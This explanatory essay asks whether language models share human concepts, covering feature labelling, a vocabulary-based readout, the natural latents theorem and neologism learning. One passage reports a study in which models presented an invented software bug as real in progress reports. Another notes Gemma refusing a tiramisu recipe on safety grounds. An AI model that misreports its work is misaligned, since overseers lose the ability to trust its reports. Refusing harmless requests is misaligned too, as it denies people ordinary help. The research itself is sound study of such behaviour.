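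In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a representation needs two kinds of relation to the world. First, it must carry information about a thing because the two are causally linked, as smoke is to fire. Text can provide this link indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have told them about it. Second, the system must have acquired the function of getting something right, so that it can also get it wrong. Predicting the next word doesn't give a model the function of getting the world right, since a false sentence may be the correct prediction. But developers often tell the people who rate a model's answers to prefer truthful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on these ratings gives the model the function of producing true statements about the world.

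The step from ratings to truth is the weakest part of this argument. Training rewards answers that raters believe are true. If most raters believed that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, training would reward the model for saying so. So one could equally describe the model's function as agreeing with the raters. The case that its function is to give true answers is stronger where raters check answers against measurements or reliable records.

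Even if a model's words do refer, reference is a low standard for most practical purposes. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he thinks he knows about him is wrong. Similarly, a model's "harm" could refer to harm because the word comes from people who talk about harm, but the model's conception of harm could still lead it to give terrible advice. It is also unclear whose use of a word determines what the model refers to, since its training text may include writing by both physicists and sellers of quantum healing. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that learning from so many communities may leave a model's reference partly indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

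### Who writes the label?

To learn how a model applies a concept, researchers can look for the concept in the model's internal activity. They usually label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what these have in common, or having another language model do so. They can then test the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

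Suppose a feature responds to passages about burns, broken bones and organ damage. A researcher who understands harm as bodily injury may label it "harm", while one who understands harm as suffering may label it "injury". Both labels will predict the feature's activity well if nearly all the injuries in the test passages are painful. The label "harm" therefore reflects how the first researcher understands harm, and doesn't show whether the model would group a humiliation with a broken bone.

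In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity corresponded reasonably well to whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites this example and warns that researchers like to find human concepts in machines, and are more likely to overlook differences when they use a familiar name. Hewitt and colleagues would write the label as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined yet.

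Statisticians had this problem long before language models. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that users of factor analysis name their factors and then treat them as real things. Names for dimensions of brain activity, such as "classical or post-classical" in the study of physicists, carry the same risk.

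Researchers can reduce the problem by having a program find categories before people name them. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained a program to answer a yes-or-no question from the internal activity of the language models BERT and ELMo, but made it sort the items into unnamed subclasses first. Some subclasses matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were absent from the standard human categories. People still had to examine and name each subclass.

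A method from the AI company Anthropic takes the labels from the model's own vocabulary instead. Its researchers present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, alongside a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). They measured how a small change in a layer's activity affects the model's tendency to produce each word, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. In simplified form,

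score of a word = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + … + eₙhₙ

where each h is the activity of one unit and each e is that unit's average effect on the word. Suppose a layer has two units, with activities of 2 and 1. If their effects are 0.5 and 0.1 on "danger", and 0.1 and 0.6 on "pain", then "danger" scores 1.1 and "pain" scores 0.8. The highest-scoring words serve as the label for the model's state at that moment. They often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the words "halfway" and "done" ranked highly at the appropriate points.

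The researchers also tested whether these labels identify activity that affects behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe relevant ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for a reflection. They then gave it tasks without interruptions, including a set in which an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on its progress. After the training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" ranked higher in its internal states. When the researchers removed the activity patterns for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the original model made no difference. In a second set of tasks involving hidden deceptive instructions, removing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

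This is better evidence than an onlooker's description, because the words come from the model's own tendencies and the experiment links them to what it does. But a reader still interprets "honestly" by her own conception of honesty. The readout doesn't show whether the model would count a tactful omission as dishonest, so she would have to go back to testing cases. A missing word also isn't evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the basic method covers only words and word parts that the model handles as single units. It can't produce "wave function", for example, and most of the model's features lie outside the set of patterns the method picks out.

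### Translating between models of the world

A more ambitious approach is to prove that certain human concepts must be recoverable from any accurate model of the world. But two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. A machine might predict the behaviour of a gas by tracking its molecules, without a variable for temperature. Physicists could still calculate the predicted temperature from the molecules' motion. A machine might also predict everything people do and feel without a variable for harm, and nobody knows how to calculate harm from the variables it would have.

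Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Suppose a person and a machine make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable L natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows L, X₁ contains no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
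- Redundancy: someone who sees only X₁ can work out L, and so can someone who sees only X₂.

For example, a coin may be biased, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. X₁ is a run of 1,000 flips, and X₂ is another. If the first run has 620 heads, an observer who didn't know the bias should expect about 620 heads in the second. An observer who knew that the bias was 0.62 would learn nothing about the second run from the first. The bias therefore meets the first condition exactly. It meets the second approximately, because either run gives an estimate of the bias to within about 0.03. If the second run has 608 heads, someone who saw only that run would estimate 0.61 instead of 0.62.

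The machine may not represent the bias as a number. It might store the coin's shape and weight distribution, or the whole list of flips from the first run. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the person's variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable that meets the first condition for the machine. The machine's variable has to account for all the information that the two runs share. A natural variable can be worked out from either run, so it consists of shared information, and the machine's variable must contain it. Someone could therefore calculate the approximate bias from the coin's shape and weight distribution, or from the list.

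They also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee. The machine could use either the first run itself or the second as its variable. For the person's variable to be recoverable in both cases, it must be recoverable from each run alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both results still hold approximately when there are small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's calculation, one observer uses only which side came up more often in the first run, and another uses the bias. Someone who sees only the second run can nearly always tell which side was ahead in the first. Her average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair toss. Nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possible coins. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most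 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, about which side was ahead.

The translation doesn't work the other way. "Heads was ahead" is true of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and of one that always does, so nobody can recover the bias from it. "Heads was ahead" also fails the mediation condition, because even for someone who knows it, 900 heads in the first run make 900 in the second more likely.

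Temperature is close to natural for two separate parts of a gas at equilibrium, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either part and the details of the molecules in one part are nearly independent of those in the other. "Harm" probably isn't natural. Suppose the two sets of observations are a person's medical records and her diary. The records may show organ damage that she never felt, and the diary may describe a humiliation that no doctor recorded, so neither alone reveals whether she was harmed. Knowing that she was harmed wouldn't make the two independent either, since a broken leg in the records makes a broken leg in the diary more likely. Words with disputed boundaries have a similar problem. Two descriptions of a tomato may agree in every detail without settling whether it is a vegetable. Someone might find a better way to divide the observations, but the concepts that people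 most want machines to share seem less likely to be natural than the concepts of physics.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the machine. It must make the same predictions as the person about the relevant observations, and its variable must account for everything that connects those observations. Even then, the proof doesn't show where in a neural network the variable is or how to calculate the translation, which might be extremely complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to find out which words refer to which natural variables. They suggest that many learners will form natural variables because these are the most compact summary of what one part of the world reveals about another. That would help explain why different models form similar representations, but the suggestion isn't part of the proof.

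Researchers have also studied whether data determine the concepts behind them. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one answer. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) show in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing different classes of observations, if the classes are diverse enough. The learner doesn't need to assume what type of concepts these are or how they produce the data. In the example of the wolves, if every class with a wolf also has snow, no amount of data can separate the two. Adding a class of wolves on grass lets the learner tell them apart. When the classes aren't diverse enough, comparing some of them can still identify some of the concepts.

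Zheng and colleagues' result is about what a learner can recover from data, and Wentworth and Lorell's is about what one model can recover from another. Neither shows that the recoverable concepts are the ones people have words for. A classifier could separate the animal from the snow perfectly and still draw the line between wolves and dogs in a different place than people do.

### Concepts that people lack

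Machines may also use concepts that people don't have. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. They report more success in chess, where Schut and colleagues developed ways to find concepts in the program AlphaZero that go beyond human play and to teach them to people. Schut's team taught such concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title.

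Teaching is a demanding test, because a player who has grasped a concept should be able to use it in positions that weren't part of the lesson. It is still a test of behaviour, so a grandmaster could find the right moves through different reasoning. Chess also makes teaching easier, because the grandmasters and AlphaZero have the same rules and goal, and both can check an idea by playing it out. Teaching people a concept that a machine used to judge harm would have none of these advantages.

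Hewitt and colleagues propose that people coin new words for such concepts. One objection is that better models will come to think as people do anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that machines that surpass people are likely to widen the gap between human and machine thinking, though this is partly speculation. Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words would work just as well. They reply that conversation would be very awkward if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

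Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers put the word into many requests, pair each request with one answer that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't, and adjust only the word's embedding until the model is more likely to give the answers that show the concept. This can convey a human concept to the model. When they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it kept choosing 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. With a new word for "diverse" in the request, the model's guesses became much more varied.

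The method can also work in the other direction. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers from 1 to 5, then trained a word that stood for whatever it scored highly. Answers averaged 3.8 when the request was for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but the second kind of request revealed something about the model's standard. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

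A model can sometimes explain a new word as well. In Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and deliberately wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each one meant. To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured

(result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

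This test is called plug-in evaluation. A score of 100% means that the description changes the answers as much as the training examples would. The new words averaged 92%, and the model's longer descriptions averaged 83%. But for answers that use the word "like" very often, the new word scored 103% and the description only 32%. The model had learned to produce this pattern much better than it could describe it.

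The researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When they prompted Gemma with "give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs (27.1 / 41.7). The word also shortened the median answer from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models responded to "lack" with shorter answers, but an English speaker wouldn't guess that it was a request for brevity.

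"Lack" is thus a label that comes from the model and reliably affects its behaviour, but it would mislead a person who took the word in its ordinary sense. Plug-in evaluation can't detect this, because it tests the description only on models. Researchers could also ask people to read the same description and write answers to fit it. Someone who had to give a "lack" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe might leave out the coffee, or ask what the word meant.
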